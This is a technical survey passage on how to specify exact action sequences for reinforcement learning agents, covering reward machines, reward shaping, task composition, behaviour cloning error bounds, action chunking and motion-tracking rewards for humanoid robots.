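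The researchers tested the method on three tasks: building a bridge, collecting gold, and collecting either gold or a gem. Each task had ten maps of 41 by 41 squares, and each agent trained for 10 million steps. In all three tasks, agents with the permissive machine ended with higher rewards than agents with single-plan machines, but learned more slowly, especially in the gold-or-gem task. The researchers pooled the results for the single-plan machines. On one gold-or-gem map, the agents with the permissive machine and the gem-plan machine both found a 60-step solution that collected the gem. The agent with the rope-bridge machine found a 63-step solution, and the agent with the iron-bridge machine never finished.

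The pooled comparison partly measures how bad an arbitrary plan can be. A designer who happened to choose the right plan for a map would lose nothing and train faster. The permissive machine is most useful when the best plan varies with the map or the starting position.

The machine's size is a more serious problem. Its states record the order of past events, so for ten independent events in any order it would have about 6.2 million states, although 1,024 are enough. Merging states with the same remaining tasks, as agenda machines do, would avoid most of the extra states. Levina and colleagues' later tests also let the agent choose the order, and it still learned with eight boxes.

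### Machines from experience, language and pictures

Someone still has to write the labelling function and the machine, though the agent can try to infer the machine from the rewards it receives. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) combines standard learning algorithms with algorithms that infer a finite-state machine from examples. In one version, the agent tests particular histories by trying to reproduce them, and revises its machine whenever it finds a history that the machine gets wrong. This eventually leads to an optimal policy if a finite-state machine can express the reward, but it can take a long time because the agent may need many attempts to reproduce one history. The method also assumes that the same history always earns the same reward.

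*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, drops that assumption. In its mining example, an agent finds equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a varying price. An algorithm that treats every price as exact keeps adding states to explain the variation. The new algorithm instead looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards all lie within a known margin of the observed ones.

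In ten trials per method, the new algorithm learned the mining task faster than one that replayed each surprising run 20 times and averaged the results. An older algorithm that ignored the noise ran out of time. In a farming task, where the same run rarely occurs twice, the replay method got stuck and only the new algorithm found the optimal policy. Without noise, all three did about equally well.

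The designer has to know the size of the noise in advance, and the noise must not hide real differences between rewards. If one outcome gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives a reward between 0 and 1, the algorithm may treat them as the same. The method also tolerates noise only in the rewards, so the agent must always detect gold, platinum and traps correctly.

Language models can write the reward from a description. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward into one part that scores the choice of the next subtask and can depend on the previous subtask, and another that scores each action and can depend on the current subtask. Remembering only the previous subtask is enough for "deliver a different kind of item each time" and, on the button panel, for alternating between A and B, but not for "press B exactly once".

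They asked the language model GPT-4o to write rewards of this kind, and ordinary rewards that depend only on the state and action, with 24 attempts at each in each of three simulated environments. The table shows how often the agent followed the ordering instruction as well as possible, counting only rewards with which it completed the task:

| Environment | Ordering instruction | Ordinary reward | Two-part reward |
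|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Deliver all supplies of one type before switching | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Household | Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 87.5% |
| Kitchen | Chop the ingredients in a given order | 10% | 92.9% |

In the first two environments, an ordinary reward can't express the instruction, because the state doesn't include what the agent delivered last. The language model often made up a variable for the last delivery, which produced code that didn't run. In the kitchen, an ordinary reward could have expressed the instruction, but the model had to infer from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion, and only one attempt succeeded. The kitchen result is therefore better evidence that naming subtasks makes rewards easier to write, since the other two results mainly confirm that the missing information was necessary.

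Thirty people who watched videos of the agents reached similar conclusions. They rated how well the agents followed the ordering instruction on a scale from 1 to 5. In the rescue task, agents with two-part rewards scored 4.76 and those with ordinary rewards scored 2.42. In the kitchen, the scores were 4.47 for two-part rewards and 1.70 for ordinary ones. The two-part method depends on identifying which subtask the agent has just finished. The researchers supplied the list of subtasks, and the simulators supplied exact information about the agent and its surroundings, so the tests didn't include detection errors.

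*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) does include them. In this system, a language model turns a task description into a reward machine, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, acts as the labelling function. The language model wrote a correct machine in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six were malformed. When the researchers supplied the list of events, all 120 were correct. However, the researchers trained the agents with expert-written machines, so the success rates below don't reflect mistakes in generated machines.

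The 12 tasks were set in a simple grid, a simulated robot arm environment and a first-person 3D world. In every task, agents with reward machines did better than agents whose reward came from asking the vision-language model about the whole task at once. Agents with reward machines had a 100% success rate at visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order, compared with 31% for the best alternative. Their success rate at picking up three boxes in order in the 3D world was 74%, compared with 21%.

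A detection error does more damage in a reward machine than in a Markov reward, because a false event can move the machine to the wrong state for the rest of the run. If the model mislabels 2% of images, a run of 50 images has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. Parac and colleagues therefore keep a probability for each machine state instead of assuming that the labels are right. They also use facts about the environment, such as that a locked drawer can't be open. The robot tasks show how much this helps:

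| Robot task | Labels taken as correct | Probabilities over machine states | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 73% | 72% |

In three of the four tasks, tracking probabilities did as well as having true labels. The exception was the only task that required recognizing a *closed* drawer and window, which the vision-language model did least reliably. In the 3D world, true labels made almost no difference, so the failures there had other causes. Calculating the probabilities also requires the rate of each kind of mistake the model makes, which the researchers estimated from runs with correct labels. In a separate test on the grid, they flipped 2% of the labels. Success on the two tasks they report fell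 from at least 95% in each case to 55% and 70% when the system treated every label as correct, and to 79% and 85% when it tracked probabilities.

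## What a separate reward for every sequence costs

Ten presses of two buttons can go 1,024 ways, and each further press doubles the number. It can therefore seem that a designer who wants exact sequences needs a combinatorial number of rewards. Whether that is true depends on what the designer wants. With $k$ buttons and $T$ presses, three different counts are possible:

| What the designer needs | Formula | 2 buttons, 10 presses | 2 buttons, 20 presses | 4 buttons, 10 presses |
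|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers for one known sequence, with a press counter | $kT$ | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Numbers in a table over full histories | $k + k^2 + \dots + k^T$ | 2,046 | 2,097,150 | 1,398,100 |
| Rewards if every possible sequence gets its own | $k^T$ | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

For one known sequence, the count grows only in proportion to the length of the run. The 2,046 entries are the price of letting the reward for each press depend on every earlier press, which ABABABABAB doesn't require. The 1,024 rewards are necessary only if the designer wants an agent for every possible sequence and trains each one separately. Even then the rewards are the cheap part, at 20,480 numbers in all, and the 1,024 training runs are the expensive part. (The 1,024 machine states for ten events in any order are a different cost, since a single reward there accepts all the orders.)

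A table over full histories grows even faster when the agent also moves between states. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, estimates that expanding the state to a history of length $H$ could produce $O((|S|+|A|)^H)$ states, where $|S|$ is the original number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. For a grid with 100 squares and four actions, the estimate for a history of ten entries is $104^{10}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$. The actual number of possible histories is much smaller, because states and actions alternate and the agent can only move to neighbouring squares, but it still grows exponentially with $H$.

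Often the state needs to include only a tiny part of the history. In an example from Pitis, an agent chooses between work and play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but play loses half its value for each day of delay and work only a tenth. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing for one day first raises this to 3.20. An agent that repeats this calculation every morning will always play today and plan to work tomorrow, so it plays forever, which is worth only 1.00. Pitis fixes this by adding one number per objective to the state, which records how much weight the objective has lost. On the second day, working forever is then worth 2.70 and playing once more is worth 2.68, so the agent works. With fixed discounts, these numbers depend only on how many days have passed, so a day counter would be enough.

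### A reward that restates the behaviour

A simple way to define a reward for any behaviour is to assign 1 to the wanted behaviour and 0 to anything else. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives a general version in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Take any deterministic policy, and let $U(h,a)$ be 1 if the policy would take action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximizes this utility because it receives 1 at every step, while any other policy receives less.

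The construction needs a change if the agent can affect how long a run lasts. Suppose the policy has the agent walk out of a door at step five, which ends the run with a total reward of 5. An agent that stays inside gives up the reward of 1 at that step but can earn 1 at every later step. Giving no reward after the first deviation removes the incentive to stay, and so does giving 0 for correct steps and −1 for all others.

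Shah uses the construction to argue that maximizing a utility function doesn't imply having a goal in the ordinary sense, since every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function over histories. He is responding to an inference some people have drawn from theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which show that an agent with coherent preferences maximizes some expected utility. They concluded that a very intelligent AI system must therefore pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, illustrates his argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does. Another reply, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that if it is a *good idea* to model an agent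 as maximizing one, the agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed.

Shah's construction shows that a reward for an exact action sequence exists, but it leaves a designer's other questions open. On the button panel, it produces the counting panel's table of 20 numbers, with a 1 for each correct press. The designer had to know the sequence to fill in that table, and anyone can read the sequence off it. The same is true of the one-line reward, which contains the string ABABABABAB, and of a reward for following a recorded motion, which contains the recording. These rewards are therefore not as brief as a reward for reaching a door, although they may still be a convenient way to give the instruction to a learning algorithm.

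### Most long sequences have no short description

A better notation can't give most sequences a short description. Any description a computer can store is a string of bits, and there are only $2^m - 1$ strings shorter than $m$ bits. Each describes at most one sequence. Of the $2^n$ sequences of $n$ presses, the share with a description more than $c$ bits shorter than $n$ is therefore below $2^{-c}$. For runs of 1,000 presses, fewer than one sequence in 1,024 has a description shorter than 990 bits. A different notation can change which sequences have short descriptions, but it can't raise this limit.

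This limits rewards too. Suppose a reward makes one sequence the only best one in a known environment. A planning program that reads the environment and the reward can then print the sequence, so the reward and the program together are a description of it:

$$\text{length of the reward} \;\ge\; K(\text{sequence} \mid \text{environment}) - c$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence when given the environment, and $c$ is the length of the planning program, which is the same for every task. The reward can be much shorter than the sequence only if the sequence has a pattern or the environment supplies the missing information, as the walls do on the grid with the door.

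The sequences people want usually have more of a pattern than a typical sequence does. Dances, assembly procedures and piano pieces repeat themselves, and "alternate A and B, starting with A" describes a run of any length. A reward machine can use such a pattern to shorten the reward function, but a table of rewards can't. No notation is likely to shorten a randomly chosen password by much.

### What the agent has to find out

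How fast an agent learns depends on how much information it gets from each run. If only the full sequence earns a reward, an agent that presses at random needs 1,024 attempts on average and has an even chance of succeeding by attempt 710. Never repeating a failed sequence halves the average to about 512. No method can do better if all sequences are equally likely beforehand, because a failure rules out only the sequence just tried. On average, the first attempt provides about 0.011 of the ten bits of information the agent needs to identify the correct sequence.

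With a reward of 1 or 0 at each press, one run is enough. A 1 means the button was right, and a 0 means the other one was. This assumes the agent knows how the rewards work. A standard algorithm has to try the other button as well. With $k$ buttons, the agent needs at most $k-1$ runs, since each run tests one button at every position.

| Feedback | Runs before the agent knows the sequence |
|---|---|
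| 1 for the full sequence, random presses | 1,024 on average |
| 1 for the full sequence, no repeats | About 512 on average |
| Number of correct presses, given at the end | At most 10 |
| A signal at each press until the first mistake | At most 10 |
| 1 or 0 at each press | 1 |

Delay alone therefore doesn't make the one-line reward hard to learn from. An agent that gets only a total at the end can change one press at a time and see whether the total goes up or down. After the first run and nine such changes, it knows nine of the presses and can work out the tenth from the total.

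The state can also provide information that the reward leaves out. Researchers often test exploration with a *combination lock*, an environment in which only one long sequence of actions leads to the reward. Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after 10 correct presses in a row. Each wrong press resets it, the run has no time limit, and the state shows how many correct presses the agent has made since the last reset. Random pressing takes $2^{11} - 2 = 2{,}046$ presses on average to open it. An agent that remembers what worked can return to the furthest point it has reached and try the other button there. That takes at most $10 \times 13 / 2 = 65$ presses, even though the only reward comes at the end. For a sequence of 20 presses, random pressing takes 2,097,150 presses on average, while the agent that remembers takes at most 230.

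So random exploration takes exponential time on this lock, but systematic exploration doesn't. If the lock hides the agent's progress and resets only after the tenth press, the agent can't tell which presses were correct, and it again needs about 512 attempts even if it explores systematically.

Patterns in the sequence also help, because the agent can reuse parts of it. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that needs ten dollars and earns one each time it collects passengers from two hotels and takes them to the airport. A search over the three errands needs 30 steps and has $3^{30}$ branches, or about 200 trillion. If the agent can also use the whole trip as a single action, the search needs only ten steps and has $4^{10}$ branches, or about a million. Ringstrom and Schrater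 caution that searching *only* over such combined actions might miss the solution to other problems.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can add rewards along the way to the one-line reward, but careless bonuses change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999 which bonuses are always safe. *Robusta* (2021) restates their theorem. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, a number for each state that indicates how promising it is, and adds

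$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every step. Over a run of $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the bonuses add the same constant, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every run from a given start, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Endless runs with a discount below 1 need only a bounded potential, because the final term then shrinks to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop may still earn positive bonuses, but that an agent can't raise its total by repeating the loop.

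For ABABABABAB without discounting, let the potential be 0.1 times the number of presses so far if all of them are correct, and 0 after a mistake or at the end of the run. Each of the first nine correct presses then earns 0.1. A correct tenth press also earns 0.1, which is the original reward of 1 minus the lost potential of 0.9. The full sequence still has a return of 1, now spread equally over the ten presses. An agent that makes a mistake loses everything it has earned so far, so every other sequence still has a return of 0. An agent that learns from these rewards needs at most ten runs, since it learns at least one more correct press in each run.

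The condition on the end of the run matters. Suppose the designer sets the potential to 0.3 times the number of A's pressed so far and leaves it in place after the tenth press. AAAAAAAAAA then earns 3, while ABABABABAB earns 2.5.

The theorem also has a converse. If a bonus depends on the state, action and next state but lacks this form, then for some environment and some original reward, every policy that is optimal with the bonus is suboptimal without it. Such a bonus may be harmless in a particular environment, but a designer who doesn't know the environment can't count on that.

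The potential in the panel example depends on earlier presses, which only the full-record panel includes in the state. A later paper, *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of visited states. Other extensions failed to preserve it. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers published a method in 2015 for turning any Markov reward into a safe bonus, but others showed in 2022 that it can change the optimal policy.

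A safe bonus does not necessarily help an agent learn. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the speed of learning depends on the designer's choice of potential. Choosing a good potential for an exact sequence also requires knowing the sequence, so shaping speeds up learning but does not shorten the specification.

### One agent for many sequences

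The 1,024 training runs are necessary only if each agent learns a single sequence. A *task-conditioned policy* takes the task as an additional input. On the counting panel, one reward function could cover all 1,024 sequences if the input were a string of ten letters and the agent received a reward of 1 whenever it pressed the letter at the current position in the string.

The saving in training depends on how the agent represents the task. A table with a separate row for every string and position has 20,480 entries, and practice on one string teaches the agent nothing about the others. If the agent looks only at the current letter, the table has four entries, and a single string that contains both letters is enough practice for all of them. A neural network needs an amount of practice between these two, depending on whether it learns the rule from the strings it has seen.

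Another approach is to combine tasks the agent has already learned. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". In their main example, an agent moves through four rooms with a goal in each. It learns two tasks: reaching either top room and reaching either left room. "Top and left" then means the top left room, and "top or left, but not both" means the top right or bottom left room.

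Ordinary values are not enough for this, because they reflect only the nearest goal. An agent in the top right room would know how to reach the goal there, but might know nothing about the top left one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a value for every combination of state, action *and* goal, with a large penalty for ending at a different goal. The agent can then combine tasks without more training:

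- For "or", it takes the higher of the two tasks' values.
- For "and", it takes the lower.
- For "not", it adds the values for a task in which every goal is good to those for a task in which none is, and subtracts the values for the original task.

The agent then heads for the goal with the highest combined value. Two base tasks are enough for all 16 sets of rooms, and $K$ base tasks can give up to $2^{2^K}$ combinations. With 40 goals, the agent needed seven base tasks by the researchers' count, though their formula gives six. An earlier method that allowed only "or" needed 40. In a video game with images as input, an agent learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares. Without further training, it could collect blue squares, anything blue or square, or anything that was one but not the other.

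The proofs assume that all tasks share the same environment, that actions have certain effects, and that rewards differ only at the goals. In the researchers' additional tests, breaking these assumptions made little difference. But the method combines destinations, not steps in time. It can handle sequences on the full-record panel, where each of the 1,024 finished records can be a goal and the base tasks can be "press 1 is A", "press 2 is A" and so on. The agent then needs a value for every pairing of 2,046 choices with 1,024 goals, about 2.1 million per base task, so the exponential growth is in the size of the table instead of the number of training runs.

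Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that even fewer base tasks are enough. If actions have deterministic effects, the values for a goal depend only on whether the agent wants that goal. The agent can therefore learn just two tasks, one in which every goal is good and one in which none is, and pick the right values for each goal from these. In grids with up to 16 goals, this worked as well as learning more base tasks and took less training.

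The method can fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one action leads to goal 1 or goal 2 with equal probability, and another leads to goal 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to goal 3. If goals 1 and 2 are both acceptable, the first action always succeeds. But an agent that considers one goal at a time compares a 50% chance of reaching either goal with the first action to a 60% chance of reaching goal 1 with the second, so it wrongly chooses the second. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in some environments every possible set of goals requires a different action, so 16 goals require 65,535 actions. When they made the agent slip at random in the 16-goal grid, both methods stayed close to the best possible return at low slip rates and fell further below it as slips became more common.

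For ordered tasks, a later method called Skill Machines uses a reward machine to decide which combination of goals the agent should pursue next. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, also start from reward machines, but their agent has to learn what the events mean. It works in three stages:

1. The agent gets a fixed set of recorded runs with labels such as "red", "triangle" or "drawer open", and learns to detect these properties. It also learns two value functions for each property, which estimate how close it is to making the property true and to making it false.
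2. A person writes a task as a reward machine over these properties. The agent combines the value functions into an estimate of how promising each situation is for that task, using the higher value for "or" and the lower for "and".
3. The agent trains on rewards that it calculates itself from the machine and its own detectors, with the estimate as a shaping potential.

For the five properties in their grid world, ten value functions cover about 4.3 billion distinct logical conditions, and a reward machine can put these in any order. The estimates can be wrong. For example, an agent standing between a red circle and a blue triangle is near something red and near a triangle, but may be far from a red triangle. Because the estimates serve only as a potential, such errors can slow learning but don't change which policy is best. Errors in the detectors are more serious because they change the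 reward.

Li and colleagues tested the method on the grid and on a simulated robot arm with drawers and boxes. The table gives average returns over five training runs:

| Task | With shaping | Without shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| Visit all six objects in a given order of colours | 0.94 | 0.00 |
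| Visit three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Robot: hold up the red box as long as possible | 1,538 | 0 |
| Robot: find the green box and lift it | 0.61 | 0 |

On the robot, random exploration almost never opens a drawer or lifts a box, so without shaping the agent had nothing to learn from. A potential based only on the machine's state failed there too, because it gives no signal until the first event. The full method also learned to pick up three boxes in order, although no recorded run involved more than one box. Networks that learned whole tasks from the same recordings, without splitting the tasks into properties, scored close to zero or below on all of them.

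These results depend on a vocabulary that covers the task and on labels for the recorded runs, which the researchers produced with a hand-written program. The agent trained a new policy from scratch for each reward machine. With this method, someone who wanted all 1,024 button sequences would no longer have to design 1,024 reward functions by hand, but would still have to train 1,024 policies.

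## Demonstrations: copying, tracking and inferring

Instead of writing a reward for ABABABABAB, a designer can make the ten presses once and record them. The recording picks out one of 1,024 possible sequences, so it contains all ten bits an agent needs to repeat it. It doesn't show which presses mattered. The designer may have needed all ten, or only an A at the start, or only a B at the end. If each press either has to match the recording or can be anything, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible tasks, and the recording fits all of them.

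More demonstrations help only if they vary. Suppose the designer presses at random wherever the choice doesn't matter. Each of those presses has a one in two chance of being the same across two demonstrations, and a one in 16 chance of being the same across five. A designer who repeats the same ten presses out of habit could give a hundred demonstrations without conveying more than the first.

An agent can copy the demonstrated actions, track the recording by earning rewards for staying close to it, or try to infer the goal behind it. Copying and tracking suit a designer who wants that exact sequence, while inference is better when the sequence was only a means of reaching a goal.

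### Copying the actions

*Behaviour cloning* treats demonstrations as a set of worked answers. Each step supplies a state and the action the demonstrator took there, and the algorithm picks the policy that makes those actions most probable:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $T$ is their length and $\Pi$ is the set of policies the algorithm considers. There is no reward function, and the agent doesn't practise.

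On the panel that counts presses, one demonstration gives ten pairs of a count and a button, and a table of these pairs reproduces the sequence. On the panel whose state records nothing, the same demonstration gives five A's and five B's in a single state. The policy that fits this best presses each button half the time at random, so it rarely produces the sequence. The sequences that a Markov reward can't single out are therefore also the ones that can't be copied without memory.

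A table can store ten presses perfectly, but a neural network that steers a robot from camera images will make mistakes. The table below assumes a 1% chance of error at each step. Its last two columns compare isolated mistakes with the case where one mistake throws off every later step:

| Steps | Chance of no mistakes | Average mistakes if each is isolated | Average mistakes if all later steps are wrong too |
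|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 901 |

On the counting panel, one mistake doesn't lead to others, because the count goes up whichever button the agent presses. On the panel that records every press, a wrong press produces a record that no demonstration contains, so from then on the agent has nothing to copy.

The classical bound describes this second case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it: if a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the demonstrator's states and the loss at each step is at most 1, its total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the demonstrator's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. In some problems, the excess loss does grow quadratically with $T$.

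In their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, the learner acts and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm then retrains the learner on all the data so far. The learner now does worse than the expert by roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to this gap if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back, so $u$ is small. DAgger only partly solves the problem for an exact sequence, because an expert can show how to continue after a wrong third press, but the run already contains the mistake.

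### When longer runs do no extra harm

For many years, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning with the logarithmic objective above often does much better. The table gives their bounds on the learner's shortfall for a deterministic expert, leaving out constants. $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies (or of candidate rules for a single step, $|\Pi_t|$):

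| | One rule shared by all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most $R$ | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $TR\log\lvert\Pi_t\rvert / n$ |
| Up to 1 at every step | $T\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $T^2\log\lvert\Pi_t\rvert / n$ |

The result in the top left cell does not depend on the length of the run. For example, suppose there are 1,024 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Any candidate that departs from the expert in at least 10% of runs has at most a $0.9^n$ chance of matching all $n$ demonstrations. After 110 demonstrations, the chance that any such candidate matches them all is below 1%, regardless of the run's length. The 37% figure came from assuming a separate 1% risk of error at every step, but a candidate with that risk would make an error in most 100-step demonstrations, and the algorithm would discard it.

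Foster and colleagues also trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari BeamRider player. When they scaled rewards to remove the effect of run length, the walking imitator's shortfall didn't grow on longer runs, and the BeamRider imitator's shrank slightly.

The result holds only if the expert's policy is among the candidates. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations required can still grow with the square of the length. The result is also less useful for an arbitrary button sequence, because each press is a separate rule and belongs in the right-hand column. Alternating between buttons is a single rule if the agent can see its last press.

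### Copying movements

These guarantees count each step as right or wrong. A robot's joint angle is never exactly right, so the result depends on whether small deviations grow or shrink. If a deviation grows by 10% per step, one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. If it shrinks by 10% per step, the total error never exceeds a centimetre, even if every step adds a new millimetre.

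*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that cloning can be unsafe even when the robot's own mechanics make deviations fade. In such stable systems, a smooth and deterministic imitator of a smooth and deterministic expert can make errors exponentially larger than its errors on the training data.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilize its own system but would destabilize the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Both systems would be stable if the learner did nothing, but then it wouldn't be imitating either expert. In a simulation of such a system, random commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

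More complicated policies can avoid the exponential growth in error that the proof describes, and so can cloning from demonstrations that are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the system itself is unstable, no algorithm that sees only ordinary expert runs can avoid that growth.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two practical remedies. For stable systems, the policy can commit to several actions at a time, which is called *action chunking*. The robot doesn't react to its own small errors during a chunk, so the system has time to settle. For less stable systems, the designer can add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the data show how the expert recovers. The expert doesn't have to label the learner's mistakes later.

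The robot's software also affects how errors grow. Many robot policies round each movement to one of a finite set of values so that they can use the same kind of neural network as language models. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the harm from rounding grows only polynomially with the length of the run if the system is stable and the policy is smooth enough. Evenly spaced values meet the smoothness condition more reliably than learned ones. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyzes how the settings of the low-level motor controller affect the growth of errors.

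### Why robots copy in chunks

An action chunk is a short exact sequence, and almost every large robot-training project now uses chunks. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested whether the sequence itself is what helps. They compared chunks with policies that choose one action at a time but base it on an older camera image. They also tried picking the age of the image at random for each step. The table gives success rates on some of their simulated tasks:

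| Tasks | One action, current image | Chunks | One action, older image | One action, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic, hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Much of the benefit thus comes from acting on older information, partly because people pause during demonstrations. In a drawer-opening task, the demonstrators reached the handle, waited for several steps and then pulled. A policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long it has been waiting, so it mixes "wait" and "pull", much as a cloned policy mixes A and B on the panel without a record. An image from before the pause shows when the robot arrived.

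The other reason is that errors had less time to build up before the older image was taken. In Lazzati and colleagues' worst case, a policy that uses the current state can multiply its error by about $2^T$ over $T$ steps. With chunks of $k$ actions, or a delay of $k$ steps, the factor is at most about $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For ten steps and $k = 5$, that is 36 instead of 1,024, ignoring constants. The comparison assumes smooth, deterministic mechanics and a policy that can accurately predict the demonstrator's later actions from the older state.

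On the tool-hanging task, a single fixed delay wasn't enough. Random delays came close to chunking, apparently because they combine several predictions with different errors. So chunking works well, but these robots don't seem to need the fixed order of actions within a chunk.

### Tracking a recorded motion

Copying requires a record of the demonstrator's actions. A video of a dancer contains no commands for a robot's motors, only positions of a human body over time. A *tracking reward* uses the positions and leaves the robot to find the commands by trial and error. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, established the usual version for simulated characters. Its general form is

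$$r_t = \sum_k w_k \exp\!\left(-\alpha_k \,\lVert \hat{x}_k(t) - x_k(t) \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\hat{x}_k(t)$ is the recorded value of quantity $k$ at time $t$, and $x_k(t)$ is the robot's own value. The quantities typically include the joint angles, the speeds of the joints, the positions of the hands and feet, and the centre of mass. The weight $w_k$ sets how much each one counts, and $\alpha_k$ sets how strict the comparison is. With $\alpha = 40$ per square metre, a hand 5 centimetres out of place still earns 90% of its share, and a hand 20 centimetres out earns 20%.

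The time index serves the same purpose as the press counter, since it determines which frame the reward compares with the current posture. The policy also needs the time index, because a dancer may pass through the same posture twice and continue differently each time. In DeepMimic, the policy receives a number that rises from 0 to 1 during the motion.

Tracking therefore shows that a reward can specify an exact sequence in practice. The reward gives feedback at every frame, so the agent can learn without first performing the whole dance by chance. Tracking also tolerates disturbances. A robot that replays stored motor commands after a push will probably fall, whereas a trained tracker can choose different commands to return to the recorded posture.

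### One policy for hundreds of thousands of motions

Early trackers often learned one motion each. One policy can learn many motions if it also receives the upcoming frames as input, like an agent that reads the required string of letters from its input. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained such a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, on 317,189 clips that lasted between one second and three minutes. Training took seven days on 128 graphics processors. The reward depends on how closely the positions and speeds of the robot's body parts match the recording, and penalty terms discourage jerky or unstable movement.

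In simulation, the largest network followed 99.6% of 7,016 clips from kinds of motion absent from training, with body parts 23.8 millimetres out of place on average. A network with about 1/35 as many parameters followed 98.0%, with an average error of 27.7 millimetres. In a different simulator, the policy succeeded on 98.5% of the same clips, compared with 82.0% for the tracker BeyondMimic and 61.6% for another tracker, Any2Track. Those trackers were trained on different recordings, so the gap partly reflects the data.

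Luo and colleagues then ran 124 motions on a real robot, once each, and 123 succeeded. The average error was 25.7 millimetres, compared with 22.3 in simulation. The error was larger at the feet, at 53.7 millimetres on the real robot and 29.0 in simulation.

Success here is a looser standard than reproducing an exact sequence of button presses. A run succeeds if the heights of the robot's pelvis, hands and feet stay within 25 centimetres of those in the recording. The measurements also exclude drift across the floor, so a robot could end its dance in the wrong place and still succeed.

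### What tracking needs

The formula is short, but the specification also includes the recordings, which in this case come to 611 hours, or about 110 million frames. This length is practical because nobody has to write the recordings by hand. *HiPHI* (2026), which presents a newer collection of recordings, still uses the DeepMimic procedure to train humanoids, and reports that errors on other collections kept falling as training data grew from 3 to 300 hours.

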